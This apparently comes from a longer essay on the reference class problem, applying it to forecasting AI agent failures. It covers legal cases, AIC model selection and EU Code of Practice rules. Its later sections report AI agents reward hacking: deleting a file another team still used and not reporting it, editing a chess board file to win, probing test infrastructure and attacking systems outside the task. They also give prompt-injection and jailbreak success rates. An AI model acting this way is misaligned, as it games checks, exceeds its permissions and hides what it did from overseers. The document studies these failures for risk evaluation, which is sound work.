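| Logical | The degree to which evidence supports a statement | Which evidence to include, and what language to describe it in |
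| Propensity | The tendency of a set-up to produce the outcome when someone repeats it | What a repetition must have in common with the original |
| Subjectivist | A person's degree of belief | Which known rates a reasonable person's beliefs should match |

Some versions of the subjectivist and propensity accounts of probability avoid choosing a reference class. A subjectivist can accept any degrees of belief that are consistent with each other. A propensity theorist can hold that every event has its own tendency, which depends on everything about its circumstances. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should be guided by the resulting numbers. A developer with consistent beliefs could still put the chance of a break-in at one in a billion. And if a tendency depends on every detail of one particular run, nobody can measure it by doing more runs. Hájek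 concludes that the accounts that do offer guidance face the reference class problem.

Hájek then separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version is about what an event's probability really is, given that different classes yield different answers. Hájek replies that an event has no probability on its own, only a probability given some condition. Textbooks usually define conditional probability from unconditional probabilities, with the probability of A given B equal to the probability of both together divided by the probability of B. Hájek instead treats conditional probability as basic. John Smith then has one chance of dying given that he is thirty and another given that he has cancer, and neither is *the* chance. Likewise, the new agent's chance of a break-in is 1 in 10,000 given who built it and 1 in 200 given how skilled it is. These figures don't contradict each other,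 because they are conditional on different facts.

The epistemological version of the problem is which of these probabilities someone should act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains unsolved. The developer still has to decide whether to release the agent, and the two probabilities may support different decisions. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Jonathan Fuller had suggested treating a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief, and Devanesan replies that a doctor who does so still has to decide which objective considerations should count.

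Whatever definition of probability evaluators use, they therefore have to decide which facts about the model to take into account, whether there are enough data on models that share all of those facts, and which facts to drop if there aren't. If the rates for the remaining classes differ, they also have to decide whether to report one rate or several.

### One prediction or many

Roth and Tolbert's remedy for forecasters who make many predictions starts from two statistical methods that fit the evidence equally well but often disagree. Suppose two insurers each forecast, run by run, how likely their customers' agents are to delete needed files. The procedure for resolving their disagreement works like this:

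1. Collect the runs on which the two forecasts differ by more than some tolerance.
2. Separate the runs on which the first insurer's forecast is higher from those on which the second insurer's is higher, and take the larger group.
3. Count how often agents actually deleted files in that group.
4. Correct whichever forecasts were wrong, and start again.

Say the larger group contains 10,000 runs, for which the first insurer's forecasts average 2 percent and the second's average 10 percent. If agents deleted files in 9 percent of those runs, the first insurer was wrong and has to raise its forecasts for them. No result could have been close to both averages, so the disagreement alone is enough to identify a group of runs where at least one insurer must be wrong. Each correction reduces that insurer's overall error by at least a set amount. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections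 have to end, and by then the insurers rarely disagree. In Roth and Tolbert's example, roughly 34,000 cases are enough to bring two methods within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 percent of cases.

A tolerance of 5 percentage points is too coarse for break-ins. The rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200 differ by less than half a percentage point, so the procedure would treat them as agreeing. But counting break-ins is enough to distinguish two flat rates like these. Over 2,000 runs of the new agent, there would probably be none at the first rate and about ten at the second.

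If the agent runs only once and breaks into a computer, that single case doesn't rule out either rate, because neither implied that a break-in was impossible.

Whether a new model's failure counts as one case or many depends on whether the forecaster counts models or runs. A popular agent produces millions of runs, so a developer counting runs may be able to choose between the rates from different reference classes within days of release. If the cases are models, the new agent is a single case and there may be only a dozen comparable ones. A disaster that happens only once is a single case under either count. Before release, the developer mostly wants to know whether the model has a tendency to break into computers. Tests provide some runs, but Roth and Tolbert's result requires the data to come from the same distribution as the cases being predicted, and customers may use the agent in ways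 that the tests didn't cover.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), Höltgen argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In Höltgen's view, every probability comes from a prediction method, in which someone chooses which features of a situation to consider and then applies a calculation to them. Different methods give different numbers, and there is no true probability to compare them with.

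Höltgen judges a method by whether it is calibrated, meaning that its predictions for a set of cases add up to the number of events that occur. If the predictions for 1,000 runs add up to 5, there should be 5 break-ins. One method may be calibrated on a single developer's agents and another on all highly skilled agents. The forecaster should choose the method likely to be calibrated on the cases that matter for the decision. Höltgen shows that if a policy's predictions are calibrated on every group of cases with equal stakes, a decision-maker can correctly calculate how well the policy will turn out overall, and so choose the better of two policies.

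If a method's past predictions were well calibrated, that is some reason to expect its future predictions to be well calibrated too. Höltgen's mathematics implies that if a method's predictions are 20 percentage points too high on average across a whole population, the error will appear smaller than 5 points in at most about 0.4 percent of samples of 500 cases. But a good record is evidence about future cases only if they are like a sample from the same population, and runs of a model with new abilities may not be.

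Höltgen and Hájek disagree less than they seem to, since both deny that an event has one true probability independent of how someone describes it. Höltgen objects that Hájek's conditions don't fix a number either. Two mortality tables can give different figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen with consumption, just as two laboratories can report different break-in rates for the same class of agents. But in Höltgen's account, the forecaster must still choose which cases to calibrate the predictions on. A company with millions of similar runs can make that choice fairly easily. For a few decisions with very high stakes, Höltgen admits that calibration is too much to hope for and suggests that risk aversion may be more sensible. Denying the reference class problem therefore helps little with the rare, severe failures that regulators worry about most.

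### How much the choice can matter

The choice of class can change an estimate by a factor of more than a thousand. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at everything) would cause human extinction by 2070. The estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses, interprets and combines the classes.

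The table shows five of the classes, with the range of rates that Freitas-Groff found in each and a weighted average.

| Reference class | What the rate measures | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species, such as humans | Share of other species that died out as a result | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
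| Consumer products, such as cars and medicines | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | Chance that one kills everyone, extrapolated from smaller incidents | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other suggested extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Superhuman AI would fit at least loosely into all of these classes, and Freitas-Groff gives reasons for and against each. For example, the comparison with intelligent species matches a common argument about AI risk, but species may die out for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The rules described above don't help much, because none of the five classes contains all the others, nobody has data on their overlap, and none is plausibly homogeneous.

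Even after choosing a class, a forecaster has to make other choices that affect the estimate. The average for intelligent species is 6.7 percent using an arithmetic mean but only 0.5 percent using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest figures. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions depends on an assumption about how to treat a record of zero. Freitas-Groff's assumption gives an estimated chance of 0.5 divided by one more than the number of threatening inventions so far. The result is about 6 percent if seven inventions are counted and about 0.6 percent if eighty are, and deciding which inventions seemed threatening is a matter of judgment.

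Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps countering with the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff accepts that the objection has some force but still finds the exercise informative. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the range shows which numbers are reasonable to consider and what someone has to believe to reach an extreme answer. The more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

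An evaluator can likewise give both rates for the new agent, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200, and explain what would justify each. The lower rate is reasonable if the developer's methods will still work on a much more skilled agent, and the higher rate is reasonable if hacking skill matters more than who built the agent. Both of these assumptions are easier to test than a claim that a break-in was or wasn't foreseeable.

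## Using data to choose between rival classes

When the records of earlier cases are detailed enough, an evaluator can check which class predicts best. Legal scholars have argued since the 1990s about how far such checks can settle the choice of class. Much of the argument concerns Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose prison sentence depended on which other smugglers the court compared him with.

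### The heroin on seven earlier trips

Shonubi flew into New York's JFK airport from Nigeria in December 1991 with 103 balloons in his gut, holding 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury later convicted him of importing it. He worked as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven other trips to Nigeria since September 1990.

US sentencing guidelines required the judge to count any heroin from those trips too, and to punish it as severely as if a jury had convicted Shonubi of importing it. Newman (1997) explains in *United States v. Shonubi* that the guidelines set 78 to 97 months in prison for 400 to 700 grams of heroin, but 151 to 188 months for 3 to 10 kilograms. Nobody had weighed any heroin from the earlier trips, so Weinstein had to estimate the amount.

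Weinstein first estimated the total at eight times the amount from Shonubi's last trip and sentenced him to 151 months. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the sentence (Cardamone, 1993). It wanted "specific evidence" of the quantities, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

Weinstein then turned to a reference class of 117 Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at JFK during the period of Shonubi's eight trips. Government records listed their loads, which averaged 432.1 grams, very close to Shonubi's. The prosecution's expert, David Boyum, had a computer pick seven of the 117 loads at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. Others started from different assumptions, as the table shows.

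| Who made the estimate | Assumption about the earlier trips | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weinstein, at the first sentencing | Shonubi carried 427.4 grams every time | 3,419 grams on all eight trips |
| Boyum, for the prosecution | Each load was like a random pick from the 117 | 99 percent chance of at least 2,090 grams on the seven earlier trips |
| A panel of experts appointed by the court | The loads grew from the smallest of the 117 to 427.4 grams | 1,479 or 1,930 grams on all eight trips, depending on how fast he learned |
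| Weinstein, at the second sentencing | The earlier the trip, the less likely it involved heroin and the smaller the load | 2,110 grams on all eight trips |

The main dispute was whether the 117 smugglers resembled Shonubi on his early trips. The defense's expert, Michael Finkelstein, pointed out that smugglers probably carry more as they gain experience, and that bigger loads are probably easier to detect. If so, the records would mostly describe experienced smugglers. Weinstein answered that beginners practise by swallowing grapes and are more likely to get caught. A panel member sided with Finkelstein after filling 103 balloons with powdered sugar to get a sense of the task. The data could not settle the dispute because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains, the records did not show how many trips each smuggler had made. Other information about the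 trade favored Weinstein, since the gangs apparently had couriers practise for weeks so that even their first loads would be full.

Weinstein settled on a total between 1 and 3 kilograms and, after an increase for Shonubi's perjury, again sentenced him to 151 months. Statisticians who later reanalyzed the case found a total above 3 kilograms doubtful because it depended on a few unusually large loads. But they put the total above 1 kilogram even on assumptions that favored Shonubi. The experts' disagreement therefore made little difference to the sentence, which depended much more on whether a judge could use other smugglers' loads at all.

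The appeals court ruled that he could not. Newman wrote that specific evidence had to be about what Shonubi himself had done, and the records described 117 other people. The court ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams, with the increase for perjury. Weinstein complied in May 1997, and Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997) reported that he reduced the sentence. He still called the rule "a denigration of the modern evidentiary principles" that let judges weigh all kinds of evidence freely. The Second Circuit has kept the rule, and its opinion in *United States v. Pauling* (2019) cites both appeals.

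Kotsoglou (2022) argues in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that a rule like this is a political choice, made out of respect for people as individuals, and that statistics can neither support nor refute it. That seems right, and it limits how far the case applies to foreseeability. The court was deciding what one man had done and how long to imprison him. The question of what a developer should have expected is about a forecast, and other developers' experience is an obvious source for one.

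### A matter for argument

Shonubi belonged to both the class of bridge toll collectors and the class of Nigerian heroin couriers. Everyone thinks the class of couriers is the right one, but it is harder to say why, and harder still to choose between two classes that both look sensible. Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, used this difficulty to argue against scholars who try to put a number on the strength of a piece of evidence.

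A DNA match between a suspect and a crime scene is strong evidence if the profile is rare, but a profile may be rare in one population and common in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen and Pardo argue that nothing in the natural world picks out one population as the right one, so any figure for the profile's rarity is arbitrary. They expected the choice of reference class to remain "the subject of argument and, ultimately, judgment". Rhee (2007), in *Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class*, agreed and called the objectivity of such numbers "illusory".

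Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, agreed that the problem is everywhere, but replied that people who use these models never assumed each item of evidence has one correct class that anyone could find without judgment. An expert can report figures for several classes. In a Florida murder case, for example, a DNA expert gave separate figures for African Americans, Caucasians and Hispanics, since the killer could have come from any of them. In a California case, however, an FBI analyst testified that about 1 in 250,000 Hispanic people would share the killer's profile, and an appeals court objected in 2003 that nobody knew the killer was Hispanic.

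Allen and Pardo are right that someone has to exercise judgment. That would be a decisive objection only if one judgment were as good as another, and Franklin gives a reason to doubt that in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*. People and animals constantly judge risks from past experience, such as the risk that a lion is behind a rock, and they would not survive if they couldn't tell the few relevant classes from the many irrelevant ones. But a court choosing between two plausible classes of AI agents lacks the repeated practice and quick feedback that people get when they judge everyday risks.

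### Narrow classes as overfitted models

*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) proposes a way to make the choice between reference classes less subjective. Cheng imagines a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and sues the company responsible. Most US courts would let her case go to a jury if studies showed that the exposure at least doubled her risk, so she wants her risk without the spill to look small. Her lawyer will compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. If she smokes, the company will compare her with smokers. Competent lawyers propose only classes that sound reasonable, so common sense is of little help in choosing between them.

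Cheng argues that a reference class is a kind of statistical model, and that statisticians already have methods for choosing between models. Suppose we want to predict students' grades from the hours they study, and we plot the data for a few dozen students. A straight line through the points may miss a real bend in the relationship. A very wavy curve can pass close to every point, but many of its waves will reflect accidents, such as one student being ill during the exam. Such a curve is overfitted, so it will predict the next group of students' grades worse than a simpler curve would.

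If a reference class is too narrow, its rate depends on chance in a few cases. A class that is too broad ignores differences that would improve the prediction. Statisticians have devised scores that reward a model for fitting the data and penalize it for complexity, and Cheng proposes that courts use them to compare classes.

Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the best possible model of anything. But in court, each side proposes a reference class, and the court only has to decide which of the two is better.

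### A worked example

One widely used score is the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, which for a set of reference classes is the number of separate failure rates. L is the likelihood, the probability the model gives to the observed results when its rates are set to fit them as closely as possible, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. A better fit lowers the score, and each additional rate raises it by 2. The preferred model is the one with the lowest score.

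Suppose several agents have completed a total of 400 test runs and failed in 12. The simplest model gives every run the same failure rate, 12 out of 400, or 3 percent. The likelihood is 0.03 to the 12th power, for the failures, times 0.97 to the 388th power, for the successes. Its natural logarithm is about −53.9, so the AIC is 2 + 107.8 = 109.8.

An evaluator could also divide the runs by whether the agent had network access, and then by which of two vendors built it. The table compares the three models.

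| Model | Failures | k | −2 ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all runs | 12 of 400 | 1 | 107.8 | 109.8 |
| Split by network access | 10 of 100 with access, 2 of 300 without | 2 | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| Split by access and vendor | 6 of 50 and 4 of 50 with access, 1 of 150 for each vendor without | 4 | 88.6 | 96.6 |

Splitting by access improves the fit by almost 19 points and adds a complexity penalty of 2, so it is clearly worthwhile. Splitting again by vendor improves the fit by less than half a point and adds a penalty of 4. Among agents with network access, one vendor's failed in 12 percent of runs and the other's in 8 percent, but with only 50 runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. An evaluator should therefore split by access alone and judge a new agent with network access against a failure rate of 10 percent, not 3 percent.

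The same method can test a claim a developer might make in court. Suppose the second vendor argues that its own agents are the right class, since they failed in only 5 of 200 runs, or 2.5 percent, while the other vendor's agents failed in 7 of 200. Splitting the runs by vendor alone gives an AIC of 111.4, which is worse than not splitting them. Based on these data, the vendor has no reason to expect fewer failures than its rival.

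AIC also provides a rule for how large a difference must be to justify splitting a class, which the philosophers' idea of a homogeneous class lacked.

### Intersecting the relevant features

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, thought courts could use a simpler method. They should find the features correlated with the outcome, then use the class of cases that share all of them with the case at hand. For Shonubi, the class would be Nigerian drug couriers at JFK during the period of his trips. Collecting bridge tolls is not one of the features because there is no evidence that it is related to how much heroin someone swallows.

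A feature can be correlated with the outcome and still add nothing if another feature already provides the same information. If every agent with network access also has a web browser, there is no point in listing the browser as well. Two features may also matter in combination even though neither matters alone. Hacking skill, for instance, might make no difference until the agent also has network access.

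Evidence that a feature is relevant can come from the data or from general knowledge. Franklin wants courts to scrutinize claims to general knowledge in the usual way, by cross-examining the expert who makes them. This is more practical than a formula because a judge can follow an argument about whether network access makes break-ins easier.

In the worked example, Franklin's method leads to the same class as AIC if the evaluator treats the small difference between the vendors as chance. Deciding whether it is chance still requires a statistical rule, so the method is slightly less simple than it looks.

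Franklin accepts AIC as a respectable choice but doubts that its preference for simple models has a firm basis. Physicists have good reason to expect simple laws. It is less clear that a model with fewer rates will predict better in a complicated subject like economics, and the behavior of AI agents looks more like economics in this respect. One alternative Franklin describes, cross-validation, measures prediction directly. The evaluator leaves out one of the 400 runs, predicts it from the failure rate of the other runs in its class, squares the error, and does the same for every run. The squared errors add up to 11.7 with one rate for all runs, 11.2 with the split by access, and 11.3 with the further split by vendor. The split by access again does best, by a small margin. An evaluator can have more confidence in a class that does best under both methods.

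Very few cases may share every relevant feature. Franklin's example of a usable small class is twenty cars, eighteen of which went through a red light. That gives a rate of 90 percent, and a standard calculation gives its uncertainty. The uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

If the class is empty, the evaluator has to use broader classes that share only some of the features. When their rates are close, the choice between them hardly matters. When the rates conflict, as with the rich Texans and the poor philosophers, Franklin concedes that the problem of combining them "unfortunately is unsolved". Even a correct combination would be unreliable, and the parties may be left arguing about which feature matters more, which is close to Allen and Pardo's original point.

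The new agent described earlier belongs to a class with no past cases if its developer has never built such a skilled agent before. AIC can't help here, because a model can assign any failure rate to skilled agents from this developer without changing how well it fits the existing data. Actuaries have methods for weighting a class with few cases against a broader one, but an empty class has no data to weight.

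### How a good score can mislead

Cheng's proposal relies on the two sides to propose the right candidate classes. Suppose that in the dispute over the 400 runs, one side proposes the vendor's record, the other proposes all the runs together, and nobody mentions network access. Pooling has the lower AIC, 109.8 against 111.4, so the court adopts a rate of 3 percent for an agent that will probably fail in 10 percent of its runs. In a lawsuit, the injured person's lawyer has a motive to look for the missing feature. Before release there may be no opponent, so an evaluator has to propose the classes that a critic of the model would propose.

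A candidate can also get an undeservedly good score if someone designs it after seeing the results. Suppose that in 700 runs, spread evenly over the week, an agent fails once, on a Tuesday. Treating all days alike gives an AIC of 17.1, and separating Tuesdays from the other days gives 15.2. The lower score is better, so an evaluator using AIC would choose the split and conclude that the agent fails in 1 percent of runs on Tuesdays and never on other days. AIC's penalty is an approximation that works well only with plenty of data, and one failure is not enough. Severe failures are usually rare, so this weakness affects the cases that matter most.

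Philosophers have discussed a related trick, called the sub-family problem. AIC penalizes a model only for the quantities it estimates from the data. Someone who has already looked at the 400 runs could propose a model with rates of exactly 12 percent, 8 percent and 1 in 150, and claim that it estimates nothing. With k equal to 0, its AIC is 88.6, and the most finely divided model now scores better than all the others. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* defends an "Independent Motivation Requirement" as a condition for using such scores sensibly. In practice, an evaluator should write down which features to compare, and why, before looking at which runs failed.

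Even a well-motivated feature is useless if nobody recorded it. Finkelstein's theory about experienced smugglers was reasonable, but no one could test it without records of how many earlier trips each smuggler had made. Test records for agents have the same problem if they omit, for example, which tools the agent could use. A missing feature can also distort the apparent effect of a recorded one. If testers gave network access mainly to agents working on difficult tasks, the difficulty may have caused the failures. The 10 percent rate would then be too high for a new agent that has network access but does easy work.

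The calculation of L also assumes that the runs are independent, so that one failure does not make another more likely. Testers often run the same task many times, which breaks this assumption. Suppose the 400 runs came from 40 tasks, each run ten times, and that all ten failures with network access came from one task and both failures without access came from another. Counting tasks instead of runs, the agents failed on 1 of 10 tasks with access and 1 of 30 without. Using one rate for all tasks now gives an AIC of 17.9, and splitting by access gives 19.3. AIC therefore no longer supports the split, even though every run had the same result as before.

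No score can show that the new model resembles the old ones. The figure of 427.4 grams in Shonubi's case was itself an estimate. A chemist had picked four of the 103 balloons at random, averaged the amount of heroin in them, and multiplied by 103. Weinstein asked why the appeals court accepted this estimate but rejected the one for the earlier trips. Part of Newman's answer came from Finkelstein, who distinguished a random sample from a set of cases selected in some other way. The chemist's random choice gave every balloon the same chance of being picked. The 117 smugglers were in the records because officers had caught them, and whatever got them caught might also be related to how much they carried.

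An evaluator who tests a new agent on a random sample of its future tasks is in the chemist's position. If the evaluator relies on the records of earlier agents instead, they are in Weinstein's position and need a separate reason to believe that the new agent will behave as the earlier ones did.

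## Deciding which earlier models count as similar

People usually expect a new agent to behave like earlier ones because they share a feature, such as the same developer, similar training, similar skill or the same tools. A shared feature helps predict failures only if the agents that share it fail at similar rates, which test results can show.

Most of the recent evidence concerns cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent takes a forbidden or unintended shortcut to complete a task or pass an automated check. Some shortcuts are harmless, but others involve attacking computers unrelated to the task, so the data are also relevant to break-ins.

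### Developer and family

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

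The table shows nine of the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

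The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so "current agents" is a mixed class. So is "Google's agents", since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Narrowing the class to one family helps somewhat, because the Gemini 4 models all had rates between 8.0 and 19.5 percent. But Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are also close relatives, and one cheated more than three times as often as the other.

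Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored the same as Fable 5.2. The true rates of these two models could therefore be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap between Google's two models.

Knowing the developer still helps, since the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the ranking applies only to cheating. Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and found Google's newest models among the most resistant. Evaluators therefore have to choose a reference class separately for each failure mode.

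An earlier set of tests allows a more exact check. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave five models hacking tasks with rules about what they could attack, and all five sometimes tried to break the rules. Each model had 475 runs. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 and GPT-5.5 in 54. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were 9.1 and 7.8 percent, which correspond to 43 and 37 runs.

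Grouping these runs by developer gives the lowest, and therefore best, AIC, the score from the previous section that balances fit against complexity. The AIC is 1,637.9 with a separate rate for each developer, compared with 1,646.9 with one rate for all five models and 1,641.8 with a separate rate for each model. The best classes are therefore OpenAI's models, which tried to cheat in 12.7 percent of runs, and Anthropic's, which did so in 8.4 percent. As before, the result would be weaker if the testers gave each model the same tasks many times.

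Those classes would have been poor predictors of Gray Swan's results a few months later, when OpenAI's newest models cheated less than Anthropic's. Both the models and the tests had changed, and either change could have caused the reversal. Developers change their methods between releases, so a developer's name may be a good predictor for one generation but not the next.

Models from the same developer can also behave differently on the same task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win a chess game against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. OpenAI's earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack the game in 36 percent.

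### Training, skill and tendencies

AISI saw no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. It concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including the training meant to make it behave well. That inference is reasonable, but AISI compared finished models and did not vary the training.

Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides more direct evidence. According to Faisal, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that holds generally, an evaluator should ask whether a model's training rewarded cheating, even when the failure doesn't look like cheating.

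Outsiders rarely know enough about how models were trained to use training when judging similarity. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies that sign it to describe each model's training method and data to the European Commission's AI Office, and to explain how the model differs from others they sell. The AI Office can therefore form narrower reference classes than a court or an insurer that sees only public documents.

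Skill probably matters more for whether an agent succeeds than for whether it tries. This could explain why the new agent described earlier had an estimated rate of 1 break-in in 10,000 runs based on its developer's record, but 1 in 200 based on its hacking skill. Suppose the developer's earlier agents tried to break into a computer in 1 run out of 100 and succeeded in 1 attempt out of 100, which gives 1 break-in in 10,000 runs. A new agent that tries just as often but succeeds half the time would break in during 1 run out of 200.

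In that case the evaluator can use both classes, taking the rate of attempts from the developer's record and the rate of success from the record of similarly skilled agents. This works only if the developer recorded failed attempts and the new agent is no more likely to make an attempt than the developer's earlier agents were.

A model's propensities are what it tends to do when it has the chance. Evaluators can test these directly and group the new agent with earlier agents that cheated about as often. However, agents that cheat equally often may cheat in different ways. In some runs of AISI's tests, agents searched the internet for solutions. In others, they attacked systems that were not their targets or probed the test software for answers, and the mix varied widely between models. To forecast break-ins, an evaluator should count the attacks and leave out the searches.

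Two models with the same cheating rate may also fail on different tasks. This matters to an insurer whose customers use both models, because if both fail on the same common task, many claims could arrive at once. Claims would be more spread out if the models' failures were unrelated. The insurer can't distinguish these cases using overall rates like AISI's and Gray Swan's, so it would need results for each task.

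### Tools, setting and safeguards

An agent's tools and permissions limit which failures are possible. An agent without internet access can't look up solutions, and the pharmacy's agent could not have used the stray password if it hadn't been able to read the script. But blocking one method may lead an agent to try another.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found a shift of this kind after changing only the instructions, giving 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and auditing all 1,518 runs. Without an instruction against cheating, the models cheated 33.0 percent of the time. The rate fell to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The remaining cheating involved fewer web searches and more probing of the test's own infrastructure.

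The improvement did not carry over to every model. Eight of the 22 still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four of the models cheated more when told not to. Developers who want to rely on an instruction as a safeguard therefore need to test it on the model they are about to release.

The presence of other agents can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents, using six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 percent did so when the teammate's cheat had succeeded. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

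The cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a new problem and no record of others' attempts at it. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A developer that has only tested its agents one at a time therefore has little evidence about how they will behave in teams.

Safeguards against hostile users also vary between models. In a November 2026 Gray Swan contest, people tried to get 24 models to break their rules. They succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures help forecast misuse, but a filter that blocks dangerous requests won't necessarily stop an agent from cheating on a harmless task.

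### The EU's similarity rule

The Code of Practice defines a "similar model" as one that a company assumes, based on the information it has, to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances". Affordances are what a model's set-up allows it to do, for instance through the tools it can use. If a similar model causes a serious incident or a near miss, a company may have to update the report in which it justified releasing its own model.

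Two further definitions allow a company to do less work on a new model. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model", and has to do so separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. An earlier model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- **Past assessment.** The model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or the company has put it through a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office.
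- **Visibility.** The company knows enough about the model's design, behavior and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
- **No contrary evidence.** The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than the reference if it meets three more:

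- **Scenarios.** After looking for risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick standard tests. The company may ignore a negligible margin of error, and small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
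- **Differences.** The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Companies have to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for what they don't know about the reference model. A company whose new model qualifies doesn't have to:

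- have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk;
- give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to help monitor that risk;
- update its report to the AI Office every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified;
- publish a summary of that report.

The company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

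In a talk that FAR.AI published as *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos gives the example of a developer that simultaneously trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three models in Anthropic's Claude family. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, has written a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks for companies to fill in. The framework's risk assessment process has a separate part on "similarly safe or safer models", straight after the decision about whether a risk is acceptable. The developer of the new agent could name one of its older agents there as the reference for cyberattacks, compare their scores and list the differences. The new agent would fail the comparison because it is much better at hacking, so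 its developer could not skip outside testing by pointing to a record of 1 break-in in 10,000 runs.

### Whether the conditions predict failure

The benchmark condition works well in that example because skill limits how much harm the agent can do. It works less well for failures that depend on propensities, such as cheating. In AISI's tests, less capable models did not reliably cheat less, so a model could score below its reference on every skill test and still cheat far more often.

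The condition on differences mentions propensities, but it covers only differences that the company knows about. A company that has never measured cheating won't know of any differences in how often its models cheat. The Code requires companies to evaluate their models, but these evaluations may cover "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which seems to allow testing capabilities alone.

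A company could close this gap by including cheating tests among the benchmarks. Gray Swan classifies its cheating test under loss of control, one of the four risks that every company signing the Code must assess. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which scored 18.6 percent on that test, would then not count as similarly safe to Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0 percent, even though both belong to the same family.

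The visibility condition encourages companies to pick reference models from their own range. This is a drawback because one developer's models can differ a lot, as the cheating rates of Google's models show. But it means the company can compare training methods and safeguards, which outsiders usually can't do.

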